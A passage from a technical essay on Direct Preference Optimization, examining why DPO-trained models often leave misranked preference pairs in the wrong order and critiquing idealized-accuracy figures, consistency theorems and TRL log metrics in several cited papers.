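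The Gemma row seems to list the wrong model's observed scores. Its 40% and 54% match the untuned Gemma 7B in the paper's more detailed results (40.4% and 53.6%), while Gemma-7B-IT scored 39.1% and 55.6%. With the right score, the smallest gap would be about 17 points instead of 19.

### The results at beta 10

The idealized accuracies for total log-probability have a more serious problem. At a beta of 10, even a unanimous vote shifts the margin by only 0.69 nats, so the optimal policy should rank almost every pair as the reference model does. Zephyr's reference model, Zephyr SFT, ranks 41.5% of the AlpacaFarm pairs correctly, so the idealized accuracy at beta 10 should be about 42%, but the lowest value in the table is 90%.

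An accuracy of 90% would require nearly half of all pairs to have a reference margin between −0.69 and zero. If the margins follow a bell curve, their standard deviation would have to be less than half a nat. A single ordinary token can change the margin by more than that, and these responses differ by many tokens.

A more realistic spread gives an idea of what the table should contain. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, measured the reference margins of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a different preference dataset and found a standard deviation of 46.69 nats. Suppose that Zephyr SFT's margins on AlpacaFarm have the same spread and follow a bell curve with 41.5% of its area above zero. The formula then gives roughly the following idealized accuracies:

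| Beta | If every vote were 3–1 | If every vote were 4–0 | Published for Zephyr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 42% | 90% (minimum) |
| 5 | 42% | 43% | between 90% and 99% |
| 1 | 42% | 47% | 99% (median) |
| 0.1 | 51% | 90% | 99% to 100% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 100% | 100% (maximum) |

The spread used in the estimate comes from another model and dataset, so the values at a beta of 0.1 could be far off. The values at betas of 5 and 10 hardly depend on the spread, as long as it is more than a few nats. At a beta of 1, the estimate leaves a gap of at most about 5 points, compared with the published gap of 57 points for Zephyr. At the default beta of 0.1, it leaves a gap of between 9 and 48 points, depending on how many votes were unanimous.

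Chen and colleagues also print a version of the table that includes tied pairs, but its idealized columns are identical to those in the first. A 2–2 vote has log-odds of zero, so no value of beta changes the margin on such a pair. The paper counts a model as right about a tie only if it gives the two responses almost the same likelihood. Including ties should therefore have lowered the idealized accuracy, and the maximum could hardly still be 100%.

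The appendix that describes the calculation doesn't explain either discrepancy. The code may have used per-token, or nearly per-token, numbers for both sets of columns. A shift of 0.69 nats is large on that scale, and the two sets of idealized accuracies look suspiciously similar. This is a guess, and checking it would require rerunning the code. Until then, the theorem is a better guide than the table to the accuracy DPO could achieve when responses are ranked by total log-probability.

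### The per-token columns

The per-token figures are at least possible. Two fluent answers often differ by only a few tenths of a nat in average log-probability per token, so a shift of 0.11 or 0.69 nats could reverse the ranking of many pairs. An idealized per-token accuracy of 86% at beta 10 is therefore plausible.

Chen and colleagues calculate this accuracy by putting length-normalized likelihoods into the same formula, which adds the whole shift to the per-token average. But DPO's loss uses total log-probabilities, so the shift applies to the response's total log-probability. The result is therefore not the accuracy of DPO's target policy.

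Suppose both responses have 60 tokens and the reference model's average log-probability is 0.3 nats per token lower for the chosen one. The reference margin is then −18 nats. At a beta of 0.1, a 3–1 vote for the chosen response adds 11 nats, so the optimal policy's margin is −7, or about −0.12 per token, and the pair is still ranked incorrectly by either total or average log-probability. The normalized formula would instead add 11 nats to −0.3, giving a correct ranking with a margin of 10.7 nats per token. For that margin, the average token of the chosen response would have to be about 44,000 times as likely as that of the rejected one, which is hardly possible for two fluent texts.

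When the two responses differ in length, the theorem doesn't determine which has the higher per-token log-probability. It fixes the difference between their total log-probabilities but not the totals themselves, and the per-token order depends on those totals. The normalized calculation would suit a version of DPO whose loss used per-token averages for both the policy and the reference model. For the two DPO models in the table, it probably makes the optimum look much better than it is.

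Gemma's per-token results are strange in a different way, because the minimum and median accuracies are both 73%. The accuracy must therefore be the same at betas of 10, 5 and 1, even though the shift grows tenfold over that range. The paper's smallest alignment gap depends on that 73% figure.

### Four votes and unfamiliar pairs

Four votes give only a rough estimate of a proportion. If 75% of all raters prefer a response, four randomly chosen raters will unanimously prefer it 32% of the time. When they do, the calculation uses odds of about 1,000 to 1 instead of the true 3 to 1, and at a beta of 0.1 it shifts the margin by 69 nats instead of 11.

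The size of the alignment gap at the usual beta depends heavily on the choice of 0.001, which determines how strong a preference is inferred from four raters who agree. A common alternative is to add one imaginary vote to each side, which turns 4–0 into 5–1. At a beta of 0.1, a unanimous vote would then shift the margin by 16 nats. In the rough estimate above, the idealized accuracy with unanimous votes would fall from 90% to 55%, and the gap for Zephyr from 48 points to 13.

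The same votes are also used both to determine the optimal policy and to score it. If 75% of a population favors one response, at least three of four raters drawn from it will prefer the other about 5% of the time. A policy based on the true proportion could lose points on such a pair. The idealized policy can't lose points this way because it is based on the four votes themselves.

The two DPO models are at a further disadvantage because their preference training used UltraFeedback, not AlpacaFarm. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the DPO objective and argue that DPO should do well on held-out data from the same distribution as its training data. AlpacaFarm is outside that distribution for both models, so the calculation cannot separate poor optimization from poor generalization.

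### A second estimate of the optimum

Yang and colleagues applied essentially the same formula to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a beta of 0.1, using the reward difference divided by beta in place of the log-odds term. They found that the optimal policy would misrank 45.5% of the pairs, an idealized ranking accuracy of about 54.5%. This is far lower than any figure Chen and colleagues report, even though the beta is in the middle of the range they tried. The reward term averaged only 0.20 nats, while the reference margins had a standard deviation of 46.69.

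With a term that small, the optimal policy ranks almost every pair the same way as the reference model. Yang and colleagues also made three deliberately bad reference models by fine-tuning the model on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. These had negative reference margins on 53.2%, 56.9% and 60.1% of the pairs, and the optimal policy would misrank 52.9%, 56.8% and 60.0%, so perfect optimization would correct at most 0.3% of the dataset.

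The reward term looks too small, though. An average of 0.20 at a beta of 0.1 implies an average reward difference of 0.02. On the Bradley-Terry scale, this would mean raters prefer the chosen response 50.5% of the time, so the labels would be little better than chance. The appendix with these figures does not explain how Yang and colleagues obtained the reward differences. The dataset's name, llama3-ultrafeedback-armorm, suggests that its labels come from the reward model ArmoRM. If the differences are based on raw scores from such a model, they could be on any scale, and one would have to convert them to log-odds before using them in the formula.

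The conversion would lower the 45.5%, but probably not to zero. Assume again that the reference margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 46.69. If 75% of raters preferred the chosen response in every pair, the reward term at a beta of 0.1 would be 11 nats, and the optimum would misrank about 37% of the pairs. With 95% agreement, it would still misrank about 23%. Lowering beta to 0.01 would make more difference than stronger agreement, since the optimum would then misrank under 1% of the pairs even with 75% agreement. So the qualitative finding still holds at a beta of 0.1, where the optimum probably misranks a substantial minority of pairs, but 45.5% is likely too high.

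### Whether DPO assumes a correct ranking

Yang and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion from the formula that DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives the chosen response the higher probability on every pair in the dataset. They call this condition DPO's implicit assumption and say that the two methods optimize different objectives when it fails.

They begin by arguing that DPO can replace the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry model with the implicit-reward margin only if the optimal policy margin is positive. But if most raters prefer the chosen response, the optimal policy margin only has to exceed the reference margin. It can still be negative, for example if the reference margin is −20 and the optimal policy margin is −9. In an appendix, they concede that the substitution holds whatever the sign of the margin, and say that the assumption is needed only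 for the two objectives to be equivalent.

Whether the objectives are equivalent depends on which version of the DPO loss one uses. The table gives both versions for the invented pair, with a reference margin of −20, a beta of 0.1 and 75% of raters preferring the chosen response.

| Policy margin | Loss with true proportions (75% and 25%) | Loss with one label |
|---|---|---|
| −20 (reference model) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
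| −9 (RLHF optimum) | 0.562 | 0.288 |
| 0 | 0.627 | 0.127 |
| +10 | 0.799 | 0.049 |

With the true proportions, the RLHF optimum minimizes the loss even though it ranks the pair in the wrong order. Raising the margin to zero would improve the ranking but increase the loss. DPO and RLHF have the same optimum here, and the derivation does not require its margin to be positive.

The paper's proof uses the one-label loss. To show that the methods differ when the assumption fails, Yang and colleagues take the RLHF-optimal policy, slightly increase its margin on a misranked pair, and observe that the DPO loss falls. It does, but it would also fall for a correctly ranked pair, because the one-label loss always falls as the margin grows. By the same reasoning, DPO and RLHF would differ on every pair. The other half of the proof, which is meant to show that the RLHF optimum minimizes the DPO loss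 whenever the assumption holds, also fails because the slope of the one-label loss is never zero at a finite margin.

The equivalence therefore does not depend on the sign of the optimal margin. With a flexible enough policy, DPO matches RLHF on every pair if the labels reflect the true preference proportions, and on no pairs if each pair has a single label that the policy can fit without limit.

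Yang and colleagues have a stronger argument when they say that a falling DPO loss does not guarantee a correct ranking. They define an undesirable solution space of policies whose margin is negative but higher than the reference margin. This space includes the optimum at −9. They accept that RLHF also produces such policies, and describe this as the optimal trade-off between reward and staying close to the reference model. The same description fits DPO when it has learned the true proportions. Someone who wants a positive margin on every pair needs a different objective, such as the constrained one Yang and colleagues propose.

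They also note that, with single labels, the weight DPO gives a pair shrinks as the policy margin grows. With a beta of 0.1 and a reference margin of −20, the weight is down to 0.12 by the time the policy margin reaches zero. With a reference margin of −46.69, it is below 0.01. The one-label loss may have its optimum at infinity, but updates on badly misranked pairs lose most of their weight before the order changes.

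### Policies that cannot reach the optimum

The theorem's other assumption, that the policy can take any margin on any pair, is also false for real models. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so changing its probability for one response changes its probabilities for others. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO finds the RLHF-optimal policy if some setting of the parameters expresses the true reward. Otherwise, DPO finds the closest reward the model can express, and which reward is closest depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

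One example has three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The reference model gives all three the same probability. The policy has a single parameter, and raising it makes A more likely and B less likely. If most comparisons in the data are between A and C, DPO raises the parameter, because raters prefer A to C. The trained policy then ranks A above B, although B has the highest reward, and its expected reward is lower than the reference model's.

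The formula for the optimal margin would rank B above A at any beta, since the reference margin between them is zero. The policy in the example gets the order wrong even with unlimited, correctly generated preference data, so the idealized ranking accuracy can be too optimistic even when calculated correctly. Gopalan and colleagues constructed the example to show that this can happen, but it does not show how often it happens in a model with billions of parameters.

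## DPO runs that lower the loss without reversing the order

DPO can lower the loss steadily while leaving most of a model's misranked training pairs in the wrong order. Chen and colleagues observed this directly when they trained models on HH and tracked the same pairs throughout training. In the run they describe in most detail, fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model misranked had changed order by the time the validation loss reached its minimum.

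### The flipping experiment

The experiment used GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, with three random seeds each. Every model went through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, with a search for good settings at each stage. For GPT-2 and Pythia, the search included betas of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, while Llama 2 always used 0.1. GPT-2 and Pythia trained for five epochs (passes through the data), and Llama 2 for only one because of the compute required.

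Throughout training, Chen and colleagues sorted a random sample of 1,000 training pairs into four groups, based on whether the reference model and the current model each ranked the pair correctly. A pair's ranking could stay right, stay wrong, go from right to wrong, or go from wrong to right (a flip).

The loss fell and the implicit-reward margin grew consistently in every group except the pairs that went from correctly to incorrectly ranked. That exception follows from the arithmetic, because a policy can misrank a pair that the reference model ranked correctly only if the loss on that pair is above $\log 2$. The pairs that stayed incorrectly ranked are the informative group, because their loss fell even though the policy still misranked them.

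Pretrained Pythia 2.8B ranks 46.6% of HH training pairs correctly by total log-probability, and fine-tuning on chosen responses barely changes such accuracies. So about 530 of the 1,000 pairs probably started in the wrong order, and fewer than about 53 of them switched to the correct order. Even if no pair switched from correct to wrong, ranking accuracy would have risen to at most about 52%.

The 10% figure comes from one seed of Pythia 2.8B. Chen and colleagues chart the other eight runs and describe the same pattern in them. They acknowledge that all nine used a single dataset. The models are also small and old; the largest is a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023.

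Ranking accuracy improved substantially, but only well after the validation loss had started to rise. Training for Llama 2 stopped after one epoch, so the evidence for this late improvement comes mainly from the two smaller models.

### The loss at which a pair flips

Chen and colleagues explain the result with a theorem about a single pair. They write $c$ for the negative of the reference margin, so $c$ is positive when the reference model misranks the pair, and the rejected response is then $e^c$ times as likely as the chosen one. Their Theorem 4.1 is that the policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if

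$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

If $m$ is the policy margin, the loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta(m+c))$, which falls as $m$ rises. At $m = 0$ the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$, so the margin is zero or positive exactly when the loss is at or below that value.

The gradient shows how hard DPO is still pushing when a pair gets there. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, write it, for one pair, as

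$$-\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The weight $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$ starts at 0.5 on every pair. At the flipping point the implicit-reward margin is $\beta c$, so the weight has fallen to $\sigma(-\beta c)$. With a beta of 0.1, the numbers are:

| $c$ | Rejected response likelier at the start by a factor of | Loss at the flip | Gradient weight at the flip |
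|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.644 | 0.475 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 20 | 485 million | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

A pair with $c = 1$ flips almost as soon as training starts to improve it. A pair with $c = 50$ flips only after its loss has fallen from 0.693 to about a hundredth of that, and by then its weight is about 1% of its starting value.

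To see how much this fading slows a pair down, suppose that DPO trains on it alone and that its implicit-reward margin $x$ grows at a rate proportional to the weight, $dx/dt = k\,\sigma(-x)$. Starting from zero, the margin reaches $\beta c$ after a time of

$$t = \frac{\beta c + e^{\beta c} - 1}{k}$$

If the weight had stayed at 0.5, the flip would have taken $2\beta c/k$. With a beta of 0.1, the fading weight makes the flip take 1.4 times as long for $c = 10$, 2.1 times for $c = 20$, 15 times for $c = 50$ and about 1,100 times for $c = 100$. Fading is therefore a minor problem when $c$ is 10 or 20, but it almost completely prevents the flip when $c$ is 100.

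Most misranked pairs probably do not have a $c$ near zero. Reference margins in Yang and colleagues' data had a standard deviation of 46.69 nats. If those margins were normally distributed around zero, 10% of misranked pairs would have a $c$ below about 6, about a sixth would have a $c$ below 10, and more than a quarter would have a $c$ above 50. HH is a different dataset, and its margins may well be more spread out. Still, these figures make a flip rate under 10% unsurprising, because a policy that shifts most pairs by a few nats will reverse only the ones that were nearly tied.

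Chen and colleagues conclude that DPO may have almost no chance of correcting a pair's order, even when the reference model misranks the pair only slightly. The theorem alone doesn't establish this, because it only restates "the margin is at least zero" in terms of the loss and doesn't show how low training will drive the loss on a given pair. To examine that, they plot the loss against $c$ for 1,000 training pairs at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The correctly ranked pairs in the plot tend to be the ones the reference model already ranked correctly.

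### What beta changes

A smaller beta raises the loss at which a pair flips and keeps the gradient weight higher on the way there. For a pair with $c = 50$:

| Beta | Loss at the flip | Gradient weight at the flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 0.1 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 1 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 2 × 10⁻²² |

But the policy margin still has to move by 50 nats to reverse the order, whatever the value of beta. Beta changes the loss for a given movement. If the margin has moved by 10 nats, the loss on that pair is 0.313 with a beta of 0.1 and 0.644 with a beta of 0.01, so comparing losses between runs with different betas is a poor way to tell which run has flipped more pairs.

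A smaller beta also scales down the whole gradient, but optimizers such as RMSProp, which Chen and colleagues used for DPO, cancel most of this effect by dividing each update by a running average of the gradient's size. The gradient still fades more slowly with a smaller beta, but the policy can also drift more easily from the reference model, which may be why developers don't choose a tiny value.

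Yuan and colleagues trained a Llama-3-8B model with a beta of 0.01, and it still misranked 44% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs. At that beta, fading would be slight for any pair with a $c$ of 50 or less, so fading is unlikely to be the only obstacle.

For IPO, Chen and colleagues prove that a pair with a reference margin $r$ of at least $-1/(2\tau)$ is ranked correctly whenever its loss is at most $(r + 1/(2\tau))^2$.

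### Hard pairs, easy pairs and length

Chen and colleagues show the hard pairs from HH with the largest $c$. One is the VPN conversation, where the rejected response is "You're welcome". Another is a question about bath toys, where the chosen response lists about twenty ideas and breaks off in the middle of the last one, and the rejected response is a short paragraph about a "bath horse". The two pairs have $c$ values of 458 and 423, respectively.

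The easy pairs have very negative values of $c$, so the reference model already ranks them correctly. Training can hardly reverse that order, because with $c = -676$ and a beta of 0.1, the loss would first have to rise above 67. Chen and colleagues observe that the hard pairs are much longer than the easy ones, and that the chosen response in an easy pair is generally clearly better. The second observation seems doubtful. In one easy pair, a user asks for Margot Robbie movies, and neither response names any. The chosen one asks the user to describe her roles.

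The effect of length is easier to quantify. Suppose that the reference model gives both responses an average surprisal of $s$ nats per token, and that DPO raises every token of the chosen response by $\delta$ nats and lowers every token of the rejected response by the same amount. The reference margin is then $-s(|y_w| - |y_l|)$, and the pair flips when

$$\delta \;\ge\; s\,\frac{|y_w| - |y_l|}{|y_w| + |y_l|}$$

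If the chosen response has 125 tokens, the rejected response has 100, and $s = 2$, then $c$ is 50 and $\delta$ has to reach 0.22 nats per token to reverse the order. That would make each chosen token about 25% likelier on average. Over the 225 tokens in both responses, the change adds up to 50 nats, and with a beta of 0.1 the loss has to fall to 0.0067. A chosen response only 25% longer than the rejected one is therefore enough to make a pair hard. If it is three times as long, $\delta$ has to reach 1 nat per token.

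When a large $c$ comes mainly from length, DPO could teach the model to prefer the chosen response's content token by token and still leave the total log-probabilities in the wrong order.

At the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, the average loss over three seeds was above the starting value of 0.693 on three of the hard pairs printed, which neither length nor fading explains. It was 3.05 on the VPN pair, 2.2 on the bath-toy pair, and 0.95 on a pair about brainwashing. In at least one seed for each pair, DPO had therefore made the policy favor the rejected response more strongly than the reference model did.

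A fading gradient cannot explain why the VPN pair got worse, because a pair's gradient weight rises with its loss. At a loss of 3.05 the weight is 0.95, nearly twice its initial value and close to the maximum. The pair's gradient favored the correct order, but the rest of the training data outweighed it. Three pairs selected for their extreme margins can't show how common this is.

### Noisy labels

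The label on the VPN pair may be wrong, since "You're welcome" is a natural reply to a user who has just said he will look up reviews. A model that learned what people like from thousands of other pairs could reasonably shift toward the rejected response on this one.

The same explanation fits the pairs that Chen and colleagues call easy to flip, which have a $c$ just above zero. In one pair, a user asks whether Austria is a good place for a vacation, and the rejected response repeats the question word for word. The loss on that pair fell to 0.19. In another, a user asks for suggestions of heavy things to put inside a piano. The chosen response begins "Just call it a dumpster fire piano", while the rejected one at least warns about damage. The loss on the piano pair rose to 0.86, although its $c$ was almost the same as the Austria pair's (0.26 against 0.28).

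Noise also limits how far DPO should move a pair. Pan and colleagues show that a gradient step raises the likelihood of a response when the policy's implicit rewards underestimate how often raters prefer it to the alternatives in the data, and lowers it when they overestimate this. The updates therefore stop when the predicted preferences match the real ones, whichever response is more likely under the policy. Their related result that a response missing from the data never changes in likelihood cannot hold for a neural network, because all its responses depend on the same weights. Their analysis is best read as a guide to whether DPO will raise or lower a response's likelihood.

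At a beta of 0.1, a three-to-one preference justifies a shift of 11 nats. By the rough estimate given earlier for Zephyr's reference model, that shift would reverse only about one misranked pair in six, and a flip rate just under 10% is not far from that. Chen and colleagues conclude instead that training ends far from the theoretical optimum, but they rely on idealized accuracies of 90% or more, and those for total log-probability are probably too high.

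Still, noise is unlikely to explain everything. With HH's level of disagreement, a model that always ranked the majority's choice higher would match about 65 to 75% of the labels, well above the 52% or so that Pythia could have reached. Repeating the experiment on HH pairs labeled by several raters each would help separate the two explanations, because if noise were the main cause, pairs with unanimous labels should flip much more often than pairs with split labels and the same $c$.

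### Responses that share gradients

Another possible cause is that the two responses are too much alike. A small gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the policy margin of the pair it trains on by approximately

$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\;\big\lVert \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big\rVert^2$$

If the gradients of the two responses are nearly the same, their difference is small, and the margin hardly moves even at full weight.

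The clearest case is a pair of responses that begin with the same words. Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, built such pairs by having Qwen3-8B attempt math problems and asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to correct the failed solutions with as few edits as possible. They split each response into a shared beginning and a different ending. The beginning contributes the same gradient to both responses' log-probabilities, so training on the correct solution alone also raises the likelihood of the incorrect one. They observed this in their runs and, following earlier work, call it the pull-up effect. It may partly explain why fine-tuning on chosen responses did not improve ranking accuracy in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

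If the chosen and rejected responses share a beginning, it cancels out in the DPO loss, which subtracts one log-probability from the other. The model learns only from the endings, and it learns little if those are similar too. The same is true of the whole dataset. Pan and colleagues derive the policy that minimizes the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions, and find that it reweights the reference model by the ratio of the two. When the distributions are almost identical, the ratio is close to one and the policy stays close to the reference model. Both responses in an HH pair come from language models of the same family, so most of the difference between the distributions has to come from the raters' choices.

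But shared gradients can't be the main reason why pairs with a large $c$ stay wrong. Two responses that share most of their text also share most of their log-probability, so $c$ tends to be small and a small change can flip the pair. The responses in the hardest HH pairs have almost nothing in common. Shared gradients better explain why nearly tied pairs fail to flip.

An update on one conversation also changes the likelihoods in all the others. If long chosen responses gain likelihood in some pairs and lose it in others, the updates partly cancel. This kind of interference probably raised the loss on the VPN pair, though nobody seems to have traced which other pairs were responsible.

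### Both likelihoods falling

DPO often makes the chosen response less likely in absolute terms, which seems like an obvious reason for bad rankings. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that the loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so driving the rejected response's probability to zero is enough to minimize it, whatever happens to the chosen response. Lin and Han saw a version of this late in their DPO run on Qwen3-8B, when the implicit reward of the chosen responses stopped growing and that of the rejected ones dropped sharply.

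However, ranking accuracy also depends only on the ratio. In the invented pair from earlier, the chosen response starts at −78 and the rejected one at −58. If they fall to −88 and −76, the policy margin is −12, the same as in the example where the chosen response gained probability. If the rejected response falls to −90 instead, the pair flips, even though both responses are much less likely than before. Both likelihoods can therefore fall whether or not the pair flips, and the pair moves closer to flipping when the rejected response falls by more than the chosen one.

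Cho and colleagues also argue that the rejected response dominates training, because the slope of the loss with respect to its probability is proportional to $1/\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The slope for the chosen response is likewise proportional to $1/\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$. On a misranked pair the chosen response is less likely than the rejected one, so by this argument it should dominate until the pair flips. Their illustrative contour plots start from a reference model that already ranks the pair correctly, giving the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Their argument describes what happens to correctly ranked pairs better than it explains why misranked pairs stay misranked.

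They list difficulty in correcting rankings and failure to promote chosen responses as separate limitations of DPO, and consider the second more serious. Separating them seems right, because the small fine-tuning term that Yuan and colleagues added to DPO directly raises the likelihood of chosen responses, yet it improved held-out ranking accuracy by only 0.4 points. Cho and colleagues note that the push from such a term doesn't weaken as the implicit-reward margin grows. A larger term might have improved the rankings more, but it would also have pulled the model further from the reference.

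Falling likelihoods do affect what the model writes. If both responses in a pair lose probability, other responses must gain it, and the preference data doesn't show whether those are any good.

### Stopping before the order changes

In most of the GPT-2 and Pythia runs, the validation loss was lowest at the end of the first epoch, when the model had trained on each pair once. By then it had learned general patterns from the whole dataset but had little chance to memorize individual labels, so its training pairs were still similar to held-out ones. The flip rate under 10% therefore mostly measures how well those patterns correct the order.

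Training for more epochs reverses more pairs, because the loss on a pair with one label keeps falling as the margin grows. This is presumably why ranking accuracy finally rose in the later epochs. Early stopping is therefore one reason some pairs were not reversed. But the rising validation loss suggests that the late reversals came from memorizing labels, so stopping earlier was not a mistake.

The fading gradient can be seen as a kind of early stopping. Lin and Han make this point about Reward-SFT, a loss they built from DPO's implicit reward and the chosen responses alone. Reward-SFT gives a response less weight as its implicit reward grows, and they consider this automatic early stopping for each sample useful. When they trained Qwen3-8B on about 4,000 corrected solutions, ordinary fine-tuning steadily reduced its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, while Reward-SFT and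 DPO did not.

DPO's weight works in the same way, with the implicit-reward margin in place of the single reward. DPO stops training on a pair once the policy has moved far enough from the reference model, whether or not the order has flipped. Training on a pair with $c = 1$ continues long after the flip, while training on a pair with $c = 100$ stops long before it. A loss that kept training on every pair until it flipped might improve ranking accuracy but damage abilities that DPO now leaves intact.

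### A consistency theorem about a different ranking error

Mohri and Zhong (2026) write in *Mind the Gap*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, that minimizing the loss to zero "can leave the true ranking error arbitrarily high". Their ranking error differs from the one that Chen and colleagues measured. It concerns the order of two scores $h(x,y)$, and for DPO the score is the implicit reward, so the theorem is about implicit-reward accuracy.

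They ask whether a surrogate loss (a smooth loss that stands in for the error rate, as DPO's does) is consistent. For a consistent loss, a model that gets close to the lowest loss its class of models can reach must also get close to the lowest ranking error. Theorem 4.3 is a counterexample with a single pair:

1. Suppose there are two responses so similar that no model in the class can give them scores more than $\epsilon$ apart, though some model does rank them correctly.
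2. Take the model that gives every response a score of zero. By the paper's tie rule, it gets this pair wrong, so its ranking error is 100%.
3. No model can do much better on the loss, because the score difference never exceeds $\epsilon$. The zero model is therefore almost optimal by that measure.
4. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, its distance from the best possible loss goes to zero while its ranking error stays at 100%.

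In DPO, the model whose implicit rewards are all zero is the reference model itself. The counterexample is therefore an untrained policy with a loss of 0.693, on a pair where training could not lower the loss by much. Its excess loss, meaning the difference from the best achievable loss, is near zero, but the loss itself is not. This distinction is unclear in the abstract.

If the loss did approach zero, the implicit-reward order would have to be right. A pair in the wrong order has a loss of at least 0.693, so the share of such pairs can't exceed the average loss divided by 0.693. With an average loss of 0.07, at most about 10% of pairs can be in the wrong order. The bound is much weaker for the order of the likelihoods. If no pair has a $c$ above 50 and beta is 0.1, a pair misranked by likelihood can have a loss as low as 0.0067, so an average loss of 0.07 doesn't limit the share of such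 pairs.

In the counterexample, the scores are too close together for the loss to differ much between correct and incorrect rankings, whereas in the flipping experiment, the implicit-reward margins become clearly positive on many pairs but stay below $\beta c$. Requiring a margin between the scores, as Mohri and Zhong recommend, could help in the flipping experiment only if the margin were large enough to outweigh the reference model's preference on each pair.

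Mohri and Zhong also prove that DPO is consistent on a finite set of pairs without contradictory labels if some setting of the model ranks every pair correctly and the model can scale up its logits (the unnormalized scores behind its probabilities) without limit. They define a correct ranking by the logits, which give the same order as the likelihoods, so the theorem assumes that a policy with perfect ranking accuracy exists. The result fits what GPT-2 and Pythia began to do after they overfitted. The scaling assumption conflicts with the assumption of the negative theorem, because a model that can scale its logits without limit can push any two responses it distinguishes arbitrarily far apart. No class of models can satisfy the assumptions of both theorems on the same pair, and real language models presumably fall somewhere between them.

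Mohri and Zhong report that Llama-3-8B trained with DPO reached a ranking accuracy of 76.6% on the UltraFeedback test pairs whose responses differ most in meaning. By their definition, this should be implicit-reward accuracy. Yuan and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with DPO, but found that the chosen response was more likely than the rejected one in only 55.9% of held-out pairs. The training settings and test pairs differ, so the 21-point gap is only a rough indication of how much the two kinds of accuracy can differ.

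## When the training log and the likelihoods disagree

The accuracy in a DPO training log can be close to 100% while the policy still gives the rejected response the higher likelihood on nearly half of the same pairs. The log counts a pair as correct if training has raised the likelihood of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, however slightly. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports that a DPO model gave the rejected response the higher average log-probability per token on almost half of the training pairs that its implicit rewards ranked correctly.

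### What the log records

Many developers run DPO with TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), an open-source library from the company Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists four reward metrics that the code records during training and evaluation:

| Name in the log | What it measures |
|---|---|
| rewards/chosen | Mean implicit reward of the chosen responses |
| rewards/rejected | Mean implicit reward of the rejected responses |
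| rewards/margins | Mean implicit-reward margin |
| rewards/accuracies | How often the chosen response has the greater implicit reward |

All four measure the policy against the reference model. None of them shows which response the policy itself finds more likely.

At the first step every implicit-reward margin is zero, so every pair is tied. The documentation counts a pair as correct only if the chosen response's reward is strictly greater, so the logged accuracy should start at 0%. Rounding or dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) may break some ties, so the first logged value can be higher. In either case, that value doesn't reflect the reference model's rankings, whereas ranking accuracy starts at the reference model's own score.

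After the first update, a pair counts as correct in the training log if the policy's log-likelihood margin for the chosen response over the rejected one is at all higher than the reference model's. If that margin goes from −50 to −49.9, the pair changes from a tie to correct, but the rejected response is still more than 10²¹ times as likely as the chosen one.

DPO's gradient weight on a pair drops below its initial 0.5 exactly when the implicit-reward margin becomes positive, so the logged accuracy also counts the pairs that DPO weights less than it did at the start of training. Yuan and colleagues call this drop "premature satisfaction" when the policy still misranks the pair.

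### An illustrative population of pairs

Suppose the reference margins in a dataset are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 47 nats, close to the spread Yang and colleagues measured for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The reference model then ranks half of the pairs correctly. Suppose also that training adds 10 nats to the policy margin on every pair.

Every implicit-reward margin is now positive, so the logged accuracy is 100%. But 10 nats can only reverse a pair whose reference margin was between −10 and zero, and only about 8% of the pairs are in that range. Ranking accuracy rises from 50% to

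$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{10}{47}\right) \approx 58\%$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

No real run would produce the uniform gain assumed here. Suppose instead that the gain varies from pair to pair around the same average of 10 nats, independently of the reference margin. The logged accuracy is 84% if the gains have a standard deviation of 10 nats and 69% if it is 20, but ranking accuracy is about 58% in both cases. Logged accuracy depends heavily on how consistent the gains are, while ranking accuracy depends mostly on how large they are compared with the spread of the reference margins.

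Ranking accuracy would rise further if training moved misranked pairs more than correctly ranked ones. For example, if each pair's margin grew by 10 nats minus a fifth of its reference margin, a pair starting at −50 would gain 20 nats and a pair starting at +50 would gain nothing. Even this fairly strong tendency would add only two points to ranking accuracy, bringing it to about 60%, while logged accuracy would be 86%.

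The other logged metrics don't settle the matter either. The mean margin in the log includes beta, so one has to divide by beta to find out how far the policy has moved. Three runs on this population, each with a uniform gain and a logged margin of 1.0, would look like this:

| Beta | Gain on every pair | Loss | Logged accuracy | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 nats | 0.313 | 100% | 52% |
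| 0.1 | 10 nats | 0.313 | 100% | 58% |
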